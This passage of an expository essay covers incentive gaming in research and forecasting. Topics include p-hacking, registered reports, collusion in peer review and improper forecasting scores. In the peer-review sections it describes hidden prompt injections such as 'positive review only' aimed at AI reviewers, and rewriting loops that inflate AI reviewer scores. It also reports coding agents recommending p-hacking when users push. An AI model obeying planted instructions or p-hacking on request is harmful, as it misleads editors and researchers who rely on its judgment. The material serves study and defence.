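| Run three conditions and report any two or all three | 12.6% | 41% |
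| All four of these | 60.7% | 13% |

Stopping data collection once a result is significant produces more false positives the more often the researcher tests. Someone who starts with 10 people per group and tests again after every additional person per group, up to 50, gets a false positive 22% of the time. The p-value fluctuates as data arrive, and the researcher stops the first time it falls below 0.05. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted using interim results to decide when to stop.

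Researchers have similar freedom in deciding which cases to drop. In roughly 30 articles from one psychology journal, Simmons and colleagues found many different rules for discarding reaction times. Some researchers treated anything under 100 milliseconds as too fast, while others set the limit at 300. Limits for "too slow" ran from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Each rule is defensible, so a researcher can try several and justify whichever one produces a significant result.

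The three also ran a real experiment with an impossible result. Students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" turned out to be nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than students who heard an instrumental piece, with a p-value of 0.04. The first version of the report mentioned only 20 students and an adjustment for their fathers' ages. The full version included 34 students, a third group who had heard a children's song, and questions on everything from political orientation to the square root of 100. It also disclosed that the researchers had checked the results after about every ten participants, and that the p-value was 0.33 without the adjustment for fathers' ages.

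Simmons and colleagues don't think most p-hackers are dishonest. Researchers who face an ambiguous choice tend to convince themselves that the analysis that gave a significant result was the right one. In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall that everyone knew p-hacking was wrong, but only "the way it is wrong to jaywalk". Their simulations persuaded them that it was more like robbing a bank.

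Leaving null results unpublished can mislead readers even if every analysis is sound. If 20 teams each run one honest test of a useless pill, on average one of them will get a significant result. If only that team publishes, readers will see a single positive study with nothing wrong in it.

### Authors, editors and referees

Brodeur and colleagues investigated who causes the excess of significant results. They collected 20,206 test statistics from manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources*, a selective economics journal, between 2013 and 2018. Without p-hacking or selection, p-values just below 0.05 should be no more common than slightly smaller ones. But the manuscripts contained an excess of results that were just significant at the 5% and 10% levels.

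The pile-up was already present in the submitted manuscripts. Editors were more likely to reject papers with marginally significant results without sending them out for review, but referees were more favourable to such papers. Overall, peer review had little effect on the distribution, and the final versions of accepted papers resembled their first drafts. This suggests that most of the distortion happens before submission, although some authors may have revised their papers to satisfy referees elsewhere.

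The method mattered too. A difference-in-differences study compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. A regression discontinuity study compares people just above and just below a cut-off, such as a pass mark. Among results close to the 5% threshold, those from difference-in-differences studies were about 16 percentage points more likely to be significant than those from regression discontinuity studies. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020) had found comparable differences between methods in papers published in leading economics journals. One plausible reason is that difference-in-differences gives researchers more choices, such as which comparison group and period to use.

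Rounding weakens this evidence somewhat. An effect reported as 0.020 with a standard error of 0.010 gives a ratio of 2, just above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level, but the ratio of the unrounded numbers may be below 1.96. When Brodeur and colleagues corrected for rounding, the overall shape of the distribution stayed the same, but all but one of their formal tests found almost no evidence of p-hacking.

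Their anonymous survey of applied microeconomists provides more direct evidence. About 30% had abandoned a study or held back a paper in the past five years after finding null results. Around half had at least once reported only some of the outcomes or analyses they had tried, while 26% had changed a hypothesis to fit the results and 18% had excluded or recategorised data after seeing what difference it made. Some of these choices may have been reasonable, and the survey can't show how often they turned a null result into a significant one.

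### How many findings replicate

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues repeated studies from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new study found a significant effect in the same direction. Of the 274 individual claims tested, 55% replicated. The median effect size, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

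If one hypothesis in ten were true and replications detected every real effect, about 65% of findings would replicate at the nominal false positive rate, and about 30% would replicate if that rate were 23%. The observed replication rate lies between the two, but it doesn't show how much p-hacking there was, because nobody knows what share of the original hypotheses were true.

A failed replication does not prove that the original effect was a false positive. Selecting significant results favours studies that overestimated a real effect by chance, which is the regressional mechanism that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Tyner and colleagues estimate from a subsample of 200 papers that 89.6% of all claims were significant, so they expected effects to shrink somewhat because they chose only positive claims. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect as large as the original,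 but less power to detect a smaller one. For example, detecting a correlation of 0.25 with that much power requires about 330 people. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of the same size has only about a 44% chance of detecting it.

Replication Index's *Replication failures*, a blog post, goes further and estimates that at most 6% of the significant results it analyses were false positives. It infers from the strength of the published results that about 48% of all tests, including unpublished ones, were significant, which is far more than chance would produce. On this account, many failures occurred because the effects were real but smaller in the replications. The estimate depends on a statistical model of unpublished results, but it is a good reason not to read a 49% replication rate as a 51% error rate. Exaggerated effects are still a serious problem, because a school that adopts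 a teaching method based on a correlation of 0.25 will get less benefit than it expected if the correlation is really 0.10.

### AI agents that analyse data

With an AI agent that writes and runs its own analyses, researchers can make extra comparisons with very little effort. Twenty independent tests of effects that don't exist have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists early that year and found that 20% had adopted such agents. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that these agents could produce many plausible findings "optimized for publication rather than for truth".

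There is some evidence that AI agents p-hack when their users want them to. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company's staff run A/B tests, which compare versions of a product. In several sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as removing readings from unfavourable days. Some users asked whether any seven-day period had a significant result, or said that removing a certain date would make the result significant and asked for valid reasons to remove it. Such requests occasionally worked. The paper cites an experiment by Asher and colleagues (2026) in which a similar change of wording got coding agents to p-hack when they would otherwise have refused. The company's team now audits completed sessions for this kind of search for significant results.

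Agents can also be too quick to claim success without any pressure to do so. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) asked four agents to choose a forecasting model and judge whether it would beat a benchmark. When the simulated data contained nothing to predict, all four produced false positives more often than a conventional statistical test. One sentence specifying a 5% significance level reduced false positives for the three commercial agents, but they also detected fewer real predictors. The agents seem to have applied a looser standard than the test, rather than searching for a significant result.

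Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, separate an agent's choice of analysis from the rule it uses to turn estimates into a conclusion. They ran each of two coding agents 20 times on the same question about immigration and social policy. The agents' estimates were consistent even though their methods varied, but their interpretations were vulnerable. A check that covers only the code and the numbers could therefore miss an error in how the agent interprets its estimates.

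*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Agents wrote two papers on AI, and 7 of the 11 people asked beforehand or afterwards thought an agent would p-hack or cherry-pick. The researchers examined the agents' code and raw output and found no significant gaming. The agents had dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results. Two papers are too few to settle much, and the company's agent was working for people who had made clear which result they wanted.

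### Accepting papers before the results are known

Simmons and colleagues proposed disclosure rules as a remedy. Authors would decide in advance when to stop collecting data, report every variable and condition, and show how the results change without their exclusions and adjustments. Leaving out an inconvenient condition is now a minor omission, but under these rules an author would have to write something false to hide it. However, disclosure can't reveal studies that nobody submits.

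With preregistration, researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data. This works only if someone compares the paper with the plan. *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites a study of clinical trials in which 13% reported outcomes fully consistent with their registration. Language models create another loophole, because a researcher who uses one to classify data can try several and report the one that gives the desired result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to an analysis with a future model, which the researcher can't have tried.

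Registered reports change what journals reward. The journal reviews the research question and methods before the authors collect any data. If it approves the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. They can add other analyses later but must label them as exploratory. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. In the model of gaming above, this sets b, the reward for each extra point, to zero as far as acceptance is concerned, though authors may still hope for a striking result.

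In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

Researchers choose whether to use the registered report format, which may bias comparisons with other papers. Those who choose it may be more careful, or may save it for risky hypotheses and findings they already doubt. Nobody has assigned these studies to a format at random, and Tim Errington of the Center for Open Science concedes in *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* that such comparisons depend on how well researchers match the papers.

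Selection could explain why the figure for registered reports is low, but it can't easily explain why the figure for ordinary psychology papers is so high. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, honest studies with 80% power would support only about 80% of them, and reaching 96% would require studies with 96% power.

Parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, offers a cleaner comparison because some of its researchers used an early version of the format. *Registered reports*, an analysis of those papers, found that 8.4% of the tests in registered reports were significant, compared with 28.4% in other papers. If psychic powers don't exist, every hypothesis in both groups was false, so the gap can't be due to one group testing more true hypotheses. The 8.4% is also statistically compatible with the 5% expected by chance. More careful researchers may still have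 preferred the format, but that would mean the other papers contained false positives that more care would have prevented.

The size of the gap probably varies between fields. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* found that only 55.5% of the articles that stated a hypothesis supported it, so there may be less to correct than in psychology. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (2026) still found a gap in the same direction in sport and exercise science.

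Authors don't always follow the plans they register. The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy* reports that of 92 published papers, some preregistered and some registered reports, only 15 fully followed their plans. Deviations aren't necessarily misconduct, since equipment fails and participants drop out. But a promise to publish regardless of the result protects readers only if referees check the finished paper against the plan. Authors who no longer need a significant result must still persuade referees that the question was worth asking.

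## Peer review with language models as reviewers

When a journal or conference accepts a paper, it certifies that referees have read it and judged it sound, new and important enough to publish. Referees rarely repeat an experiment or rerun the code, so acceptance doesn't certify that the results are true. In machine learning, much of the prestige belongs to a few annual conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Several reviewers score each submission, often from 1 to 10, and a senior researcher called an area chair weighs their reviews and recommends a decision. A few acceptances can get a doctoral student a job, so authors whose paper is near the cutoff have a lot to gain from an extra point.

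Peer reviewers get very little for their work, and there is more of it every year. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of submissions to NeurIPS 2025 at over 21,000. In *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), the computer scientist Nil Mamano writes that just understanding a paper from outside one's specialty can take hours, that the work is unpaid, and that careless reviewers rarely suffer for it because reviews are usually anonymous. Some conferences now require authors to review. The organisers can easily check whether these authors have submitted their reviews, but not whether they understood the papers, and a language model can write a plausible review in a minute.

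Many reviewers now have AI write their reviews. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, cite an estimate by Pangram, which makes a detector of AI-written text, that AI wrote 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 outright and that only 43% were entirely human work. Such detectors make mistakes, so the figures are rough. Reviewers may use AI for the quality of its reviews as well as to save effort. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. AI reviewers did better than the best human reviewers on some dimensions but had recurring weaknesses.

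### Reviewers who help one another

People were manipulating peer review before language models could review papers. In a collusion ring, researchers who have submitted papers to the same conference arrange to review one another's work favourably and hide the connection. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) cites a warning about such rings that the computer scientist Michael Littman published that year. Rings exploit the way conferences assign papers. Reviewers bid for the submissions they want to read, and members of a ring bid for each other's.

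One defence is to forbid short cycles, such as the cycle of three in which Ann reviews Bob's paper, Bob reviews Carol's and Carol reviews Ann's. The 2021 paper studies how to assign reviewers so that no cycle up to a chosen length occurs. Colluders could still return favours at the next year's conference. Another defence is to look for suspicious bids. Jecmen and Shah (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, tested existing fraud-detection algorithms on two realistic sets of bids. In one of them, colluders who escaped detection could get themselves assigned to up to 30% of the papers by other members of their ring.

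*Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) looks at how much a suspected group changes the outcomes. It suggests that organisers keep the most likely colluders away from borderline papers by their associates and put a larger group on a watchlist for later conferences. No conference seems to have tried this yet.

An author can manipulate a language model reviewer without an accomplice. A collusion ring, by contrast, needs several members, any of whom could expose it, and it can influence only the papers its members review.

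### Hidden requests for praise

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that 17 papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Human readers couldn't see the instructions, but software that extracted the text from the file would pass them to a language model along with the rest of the paper. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, ran his own searches and found 18 such papers. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two asked for both. The other three outlined the review in detail, including which strengths to stress and which trivial weaknesses to mention.

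Lin found no such instructions on four other preprint servers. He considers his count a lower bound, because conference submissions are often not public and authors can delete the instructions before posting a paper. Several authors who were caught had apparently forgotten to delete them. Mamano found that they had removed the instructions from later versions, but arXiv keeps the earlier ones. The idea may have come from people who wanted to expose the weakness. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, traces it to a social media post from November 2024 and a research paper from the following month.

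Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules. One told Mamano that it was like putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it, since nothing happens if everybody behaves. This author had previously had a paper rejected, probably because of an AI-written review, and the editors had not intervened.

Lin rejects the defence because the instructions all favoured the author. Someone who only wanted to catch offenders could have told the model to review a different paper. Mamano suggested asking for a risotto recipe, and the author replied that a reviewer would notice and work around it. But a reviewer who follows a request for praise usually goes undetected too, because a favourable review looks much the same whether or not a model wrote it, and the author still gets the higher score.

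ICML's organisers took the same view in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. They called hiding a prompt to get a favourable review scientific misconduct, even though ICML had forbidden its reviewers to use language models. They argued that an author who offers a bribe is guilty even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it. Lin called the practice research misconduct in the first version of his article, but a "questionable research practice" in the published one. Many of the prompts had nearly identical wording, which suggests to him that some authors had copied them without much thought.

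### Hidden text that catches reviewers

ICML's 2025 statement made an exception for hidden text that only detects whether reviewers are using language models, and the ICML 2026 organisers used that exception. They had two sets of rules, one that banned language models and one that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews. Reviewers stated a preference, and none who strongly preferred the permissive rules had to review under the ban.

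In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe how they checked for reviews written with language models. They compiled 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper, and added a hidden instruction to the paper telling any language model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing a particular pair is below one in ten billion, so a human reviewer would almost never use both by accident. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer was only reporting the hidden text. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

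They flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. They then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the author designated to review in return for the submission had broken that promise. Agarwal and colleagues originally attributed these papers to all 506 reviewers, but according to a correction of 26 March, the papers belonged to only 398 of them. The other 108 were not the designated reviewer for any active submission, so they had no paper to lose under this rule.

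The organisers concede that the method catches only the most careless offenders. Most models followed the instruction over 80% of the time in tests, but a reviewer who reworded the output would escape detection, and the technique was publicly known for almost the whole review period. They also say they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews. A reviewer who skimmed a paper and wrote three dismissive sentences without a language model had kept the promise. The penalty also fell on co-authors, who may not have known how their colleague was writing reviews.

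NeurIPS did something similar later in 2026, and some reviewers objected. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, found the hidden text when he converted a paper to another format. He assumed the authors had put it there and rejected the paper, then withdrew his objection when he found the same text in a second one. He thinks other reviewers may have mistakenly rejected papers for the same reason, and that setting traps on the presumption of bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own. She thinks the method may filter out some bad reviews but doesn't address the larger problems of peer review.

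Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and had earlier studied collusion rings with Jecmen, defends the method as feasible. He told The Transmitter that he had hardly ever seen such strong support for anything in peer review, because people were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI text without making any effort. The NeurIPS committee said it was telling reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers, and that it couldn't discuss details without making the prompts less effective. A human could easily write the phrases that The Transmitter quotes, such as "The claims of the paper", so a flag at NeurIPS would need more evidence than one such phrase to be as safe as a flag at ICML.

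Auer's mistake seems the most serious of these objections, because it harmed, or nearly harmed, authors who had done nothing wrong. Organisers could prevent most such cases by telling reviewers in advance that hidden text might be the organisers' own, but that would also warn the reviewers they want to catch.

### How far authors can move an AI reviewer's score

The prompts found in 2025 may not have helped their authors much. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tried one in a simple test and could not show that it helped, because the model rated the paper very highly without it. In Lin's test, hidden prompts did not change the output when he explicitly asked the model for criticism. More deliberate attempts have worked better. *Give a Positive Review Only*, an early study of attacks and defences, reports that concealed prompts frequently got full scores from leading AI reviewers. A simple detector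 stopped many of these attacks, but attackers who adapted to it could partly evade it.

Results with newer models are mixed. Li, Xiong and colleagues had 12 models review 898 NeurIPS and ICLR papers with and without a hidden instruction. The instruction raised low-scoring papers to an acceptance-level rating in a substantial fraction of cases, but its effect varied sharply between model families. Without the instruction, GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point lower than human reviewers did, while Llama-3.3-70B scored NeurIPS papers 2.4 points higher. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) inserted text into 50 rejected papers and found that even the AI reviewing system with the smallest average change had a standard deviation of about two points, so a system can look robust on average and still misjudge individual papers badly.

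Conferences can ban concealed text and screen for it, but *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that having a language model rewrite a paper once, with no hidden instructions, was enough to raise AI reviewers' scores. Such rewriting breaks no current conference rule, and it would be hard to ban because papers are supposed to be well written.

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, tested repeated rewriting on over 500 recent preprints. Their program read the AI reviewer's comments, revised the paper, asked for new reviews, and kept the revision if it scored higher, for up to eight rounds. It could reframe the abstract, the discussion and the account of earlier work, but it could not change the data, figures, equations or results. Scores rose by 1.21 points out of 10 on average, and 75% of papers gained at least a point. Scores from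 Claude Sonnet 4 rose the most, from 3.80 to 5.27, and those from GPT-5-mini rose the least, from 5.12 to 6.03. In a comparison on fewer papers, a single rewrite raised scores from the two Claude models by only about 0.3 points.

In one case, the AI reviewer gave a paper 3 out of 10 and criticized it for using only two datasets. The revised version described the same two datasets as "complementary data regimes". The reviewer listed this as a strength and raised the score to 6.

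Some of this could be honest improvement, since a clear explanation is part of what makes a paper good. But the program kept only 28% of the revisions that polished the prose, compared with 49% of those that repositioned the paper among earlier work. It also often removed the authors' self-deprecating remarks, which can leave readers knowing less about the work's limits. Human referees respond to framing too, and the reported gains are all in AI reviewers' scores, so they don't show that a human panel would have been harder to sway.

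Li, Zhang and colleagues changed only the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers, half of them written by AI, and 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*. GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash served as reviewers. For each paper, a program usually tried 20 new abstracts with each of three methods: close paraphrase, a fresh abstract written from a summary of the paper, and exaggeration of the paper's contribution. The fresh abstracts raised scores the most, so bolder claims were not the main cause of the increase. Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than those for presentation, although the experiments were the same.

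Over 60% of the rejected papers got a higher average score with at least one of the methods, but this means little because most papers would show some increase by luck in three attempts. It is more convincing that about 38% had a statistically significant increase, whereas chance alone would produce at most 15% with three tries at the 5% level. The successful papers gained 1.31 points from Gemini and 0.88 from GPT. The researchers tried only the strongest method on the published papers, and it succeeded on four out of 20 with Gemini and one out of 20 with GPT, the latter being the number expected by chance.

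Authors can also invent the results. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place, and had o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 review them. They used 200 real ICLR submissions to set two acceptance thresholds. The stricter one matched the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%, and papers above the looser one had at least a 50% chance of acceptance by human reviewers.

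| What the fabricated paper does | Accepted, stricter threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | At least one reviewer questions its integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims very large gains over earlier methods | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Chooses favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Adds elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polishes the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
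| Includes a proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Invented papers that claimed spectacular gains did about twice as well as real submissions. The AI reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and recommended acceptance anyway. When o4-mini raised such a concern, it still gave an acceptance-level score at least half the time. Telling the models to look for fabrication didn't help. In a follow-up with 50 real and 50 invented papers, the share that drew a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. The best detector was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

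Jiang and colleagues deliberately left humans out. A human referee who sees only the finished paper can't easily detect invented data either. Their reviewers were 2025 models that read each paper once and could not run code. The 2026 experiments on abstracts used newer but small, inexpensive models. A stronger reviewer with time to check the calculations might do better.

### A reviewer that authors can consult first

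Human referees can be vain, hurried or easy to impress, but they differ from one another, and authors don't know who they will get. Suppose a new abstract has a one in ten chance of winning over any given reviewer, and the paper needs two reviewers out of three. The new abstract succeeds about 3% of the time if three people judge independently, but 10% of the time if all three reviews come from one model that reacts the same way each time.

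The larger difference is that an author with access to the same model can test 20 abstracts before submitting, with an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. No author can do this with an anonymous human panel. Colleagues may comment on a draft, and a rejected author may submit elsewhere, but both take weeks. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate that their procedure takes about five minutes and costs about one dollar for a conference paper. The author doesn't need to know which model the reviewer will use, because abstracts written for one model also worked on others, less often but with gains of similar size when they did.

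Adding more AI reviewers doesn't solve this. *BadScientist* proves that combining several reviewers makes a wrong decision much less likely, but the proof assumes their errors are independent and measures those errors against the models' average assessment. If the models all overrate spectacular claims, a larger panel will give the wrong score more consistently. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that repeated reviews of a paper tended to agree more closely after two of their three kinds of rewriting, so an area chair might trust the inflated score more than the original.

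At a dollar a paper, every author could do this. The ranking would still change, because some papers gain more than others. In the experiment on abstracts, the success rate was over 50% for papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected and below 30% for borderline ones. Part of that gap may be luck, since unusually low first scores tend to rise when a paper is scored again. If weaker papers really are easier to inflate, this is the unfavourable case in Frankel and Kartik's analysis, where those with the worst work find gaming easiest. However, Yang and colleagues found that scores for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5, so rewording made weak papers look borderline rather than excellent.

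Testing a paper on an AI reviewer before submission can also improve the research. ICML 2026 offered authors AI feedback before the deadline, and an author who learns that two datasets are too few can test a third. But that may take a month, so the author may instead spend a minute describing the first two as complementary.

Several fixes are possible, but none stops rehearsal. Lin recommends that submission systems compare the text in a file with the text visible on the page, which would expose most concealed prompts but not rewritten abstracts. Jiang and colleagues propose that no paper with an integrity warning be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the warning. The models' warnings would then affect decisions, but honest papers with surprising results could be delayed. AAAI, another large AI conference, added an AI review to the human ones for every paper in its 2026 round. Lin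 notes that the AI reviews contain no scores, so authors have no official AI score to raise, although a favourable summary may still influence the people who decide.

NeurIPS (2026) is running an experiment that randomly assigns reviewers, paper by paper, to work without AI, with a language model and little guidance, or with a language model and structured guidance. The experiment should show how reviewers use language models now. If this use becomes routine, authors will have more reason to tailor their papers to the model, and reviews may be less reliable than the experiment suggests.

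## Forecasting contests with prizes

Forecasting contests avoid most of the weaknesses of peer review. Entrants give probabilities for events such as an election result or a rise in the oil price, and a formula scores each forecast once the outcome is known, usually within months. Most entrants can't influence the outcome. But the wrong reward can lead good forecasters to report probabilities they don't believe.

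### A score that rewards honesty

The most common formula is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who forecasts a 60% chance gets (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't.

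Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q and reports p. The expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second term is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the lowest expected loss. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. For someone who believes 60%, reporting 60% has an expected loss of 0.24, while reporting 100% raises it by 0.4² = 0.16 to 0.40.

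Different proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasters differently. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the true probability is 70%, one forecaster says 90% and another says 51%. The second has the better expected Brier score, but the first has the better expected spherical score, which is also proper.

### A prize for first place

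Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, but most contests reward rank. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event is 60% likely, and the one with the lowest loss wins a prize. If all of them say 60%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 10% chance of winning. If one says 100% instead, that forecaster wins outright if the event happens, so the chance of winning rises to 60%, even though the expected loss also rises, from 0.24 to 0.40.

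The other nine can reason the same way. Once six forecasters say 100% and four say 0%, none of them can gain by switching. Each still has a 10% chance of winning the prize, but their average expected loss is 0.48, twice what it was when everyone reported honestly. A reader who averages the ten reports still gets 60%, but one who relies on any single forecaster, including the eventual winner, gets a useless answer of 0% or 100%.

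At least one contest winner has described using such a strategy. In 2017 Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, ran a contest to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues point out that such contests also lead people to put effort into predicting their rivals instead of the events.

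A forecaster far ahead of the others in a contest can do better by understating her confidence, however many questions there are. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) show this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, although many organisers assume that honesty becomes the best policy again with enough questions. For example, a forecaster might know that one answer to each of ten questions is 80% likely, while her rivals know nothing and say 50%. If she honestly says 80%, she beats them as long as no more than three of the ten answers go against her, which has a probability of 88%. If she says 65%, she can still win with four answers against her, so her chance of winning rises to 97% even though her expected score is worse.

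With 100 such questions, an honest leader would win more than 99.9% of the time, so she would gain almost nothing by hedging. But she would have no incentive to be honest either, because the prize doesn't depend on her margin of victory. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two rivals of similar skill will stay close to their true beliefs if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure what the other will report. They expect the temptation to exaggerate to return when there are several strong contestants, since each has to beat the best of the others.

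### Faults on real platforms

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) examined several popular forecasting sites. Good Judgment Open, a public site whose top 2% of forecasters can earn the title of "superforecaster", had the most surprising fault. It combined daily Brier scores in a way that made the overall scoring rule improper.

The site averaged a forecaster's daily losses over the time a question was open, and a question closed early if the event happened. Sempere and Lawsen imagine a question that is due to run for a year, about an event that has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark and no chance after that. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only two weeks out of 52. A forecaster who says p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards therefore has an expected loss of

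0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

The expected loss is lowest when the forecaster reports a p of about 74%, even though they believe the probability is 10%. The false report cuts the expected loss from about 0.081 to 0.026. The fix is to give each day the same weight whether or not the question closes early, which Metaculus, another forecasting site, was already doing.

Forecasters on Good Judgment Open at first gave too high a probability that Thailand's prime minister would leave office, as would be expected from this fault. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone was exploiting the rule on purpose. Forecasters may have learned to forecast this way from their scores, or those who happened to do so may have risen in the rankings.

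Good Judgment, the company behind the site, said it already knew about the problem. It had raised the issue during the US intelligence agencies' forecasting tournament that made its method famous, but other participants voted against a correction. The company's in-house platform for superforecasters did use a proper scoring rule. It is unclear whether the public site has since changed its scoring rule.

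Other scoring faults affected which questions people chose to answer. A site that ranks people by average Brier score rewards them for avoiding uncertain questions. Someone with an average of 0.16 will expect to make it worse by answering any question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if he knows that probability exactly. Metaculus had the opposite problem, because its points rewarded people for answering as many questions as possible. Lawsen, then one of its top 50 forecasters, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community's median forecast.

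Prizes at Metaculus also discouraged people from sharing what they knew. One of its top ten forecasters said he had been commenting less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because it was better for him not to share. In a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, the organisers began to require at least three comments from each participant, but people can meet such a requirement without sharing their best information.

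Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question contest in which one entrant knew the true distribution of every answer and 30 others made errors. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time if she was honest, and 17.3% of the time if she misreported her uncertainty on two questions. Misreporting on any one question helped considerably less in contests with about ten or more questions.

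Metaculus now avoids some of these faults in some contests. Human entrants in its summer 2026 Metaculus Cup shared $5,000 in proportion to their points, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, so the money didn't all go to the top few. In its tournaments for AI systems, Metaculus ranks entrants by the sum of their scores relative to others. Entrants can therefore no longer protect a good average by skipping hard questions, but helping a rival still lowers their own relative score.

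### Contests that keep forecasters honest

The simplest fix is to pay each forecaster according to their own score, regardless of rank. Suppose the organiser pays $100 × (1 − Brier score) for each question. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely expects $76 for reporting 60% and $60 for reporting 100%.

However, someone who knows nothing about the question can say 50% and receive $75 for certain. The scheme rewards honesty but pays only a dollar more for discovering that the probability is 60%. It also requires many small payments and attracts less publicity than a single large prize. Witkowski and colleagues doubt that Netflix's contest to predict film ratings would have attracted as much attention without its $1 million prize.

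Dividing a fixed pool in proportion to scores limits the total cost, but it is not quite proper. Suppose the ten forecasters shared a pool in proportion to 1 minus their Brier scores. If nine of them said 60%, the tenth would do best to say about 54%, even if he also believed 60%. If the event didn't happen, the others would all score worse, so each point would earn a larger share of the pool. The distortion is small when the pool covers many questions.

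Witkowski and colleagues keep the single prize but award it by lottery. They prove that no contest without an element of chance can always make honesty strictly the best choice. In their design for one question, each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of winning. Forecaster i's chance then becomes

1/n + (1/n) × (Sᵢ − the average S of the others),

where S is 1 minus the Brier score. A forecaster can't affect the others' average, so the best way to raise this chance is to raise the expected value of S, which means reporting honestly. The table shows how the three rewards treat a forecaster who believes 60% when the nine others say 60%.

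| Reward | If the forecaster says 60% | If the forecaster says 100% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 × (1 − Brier score) | $76 expected | $60 expected |
| Prize for the best score | 10% chance | 60% chance |
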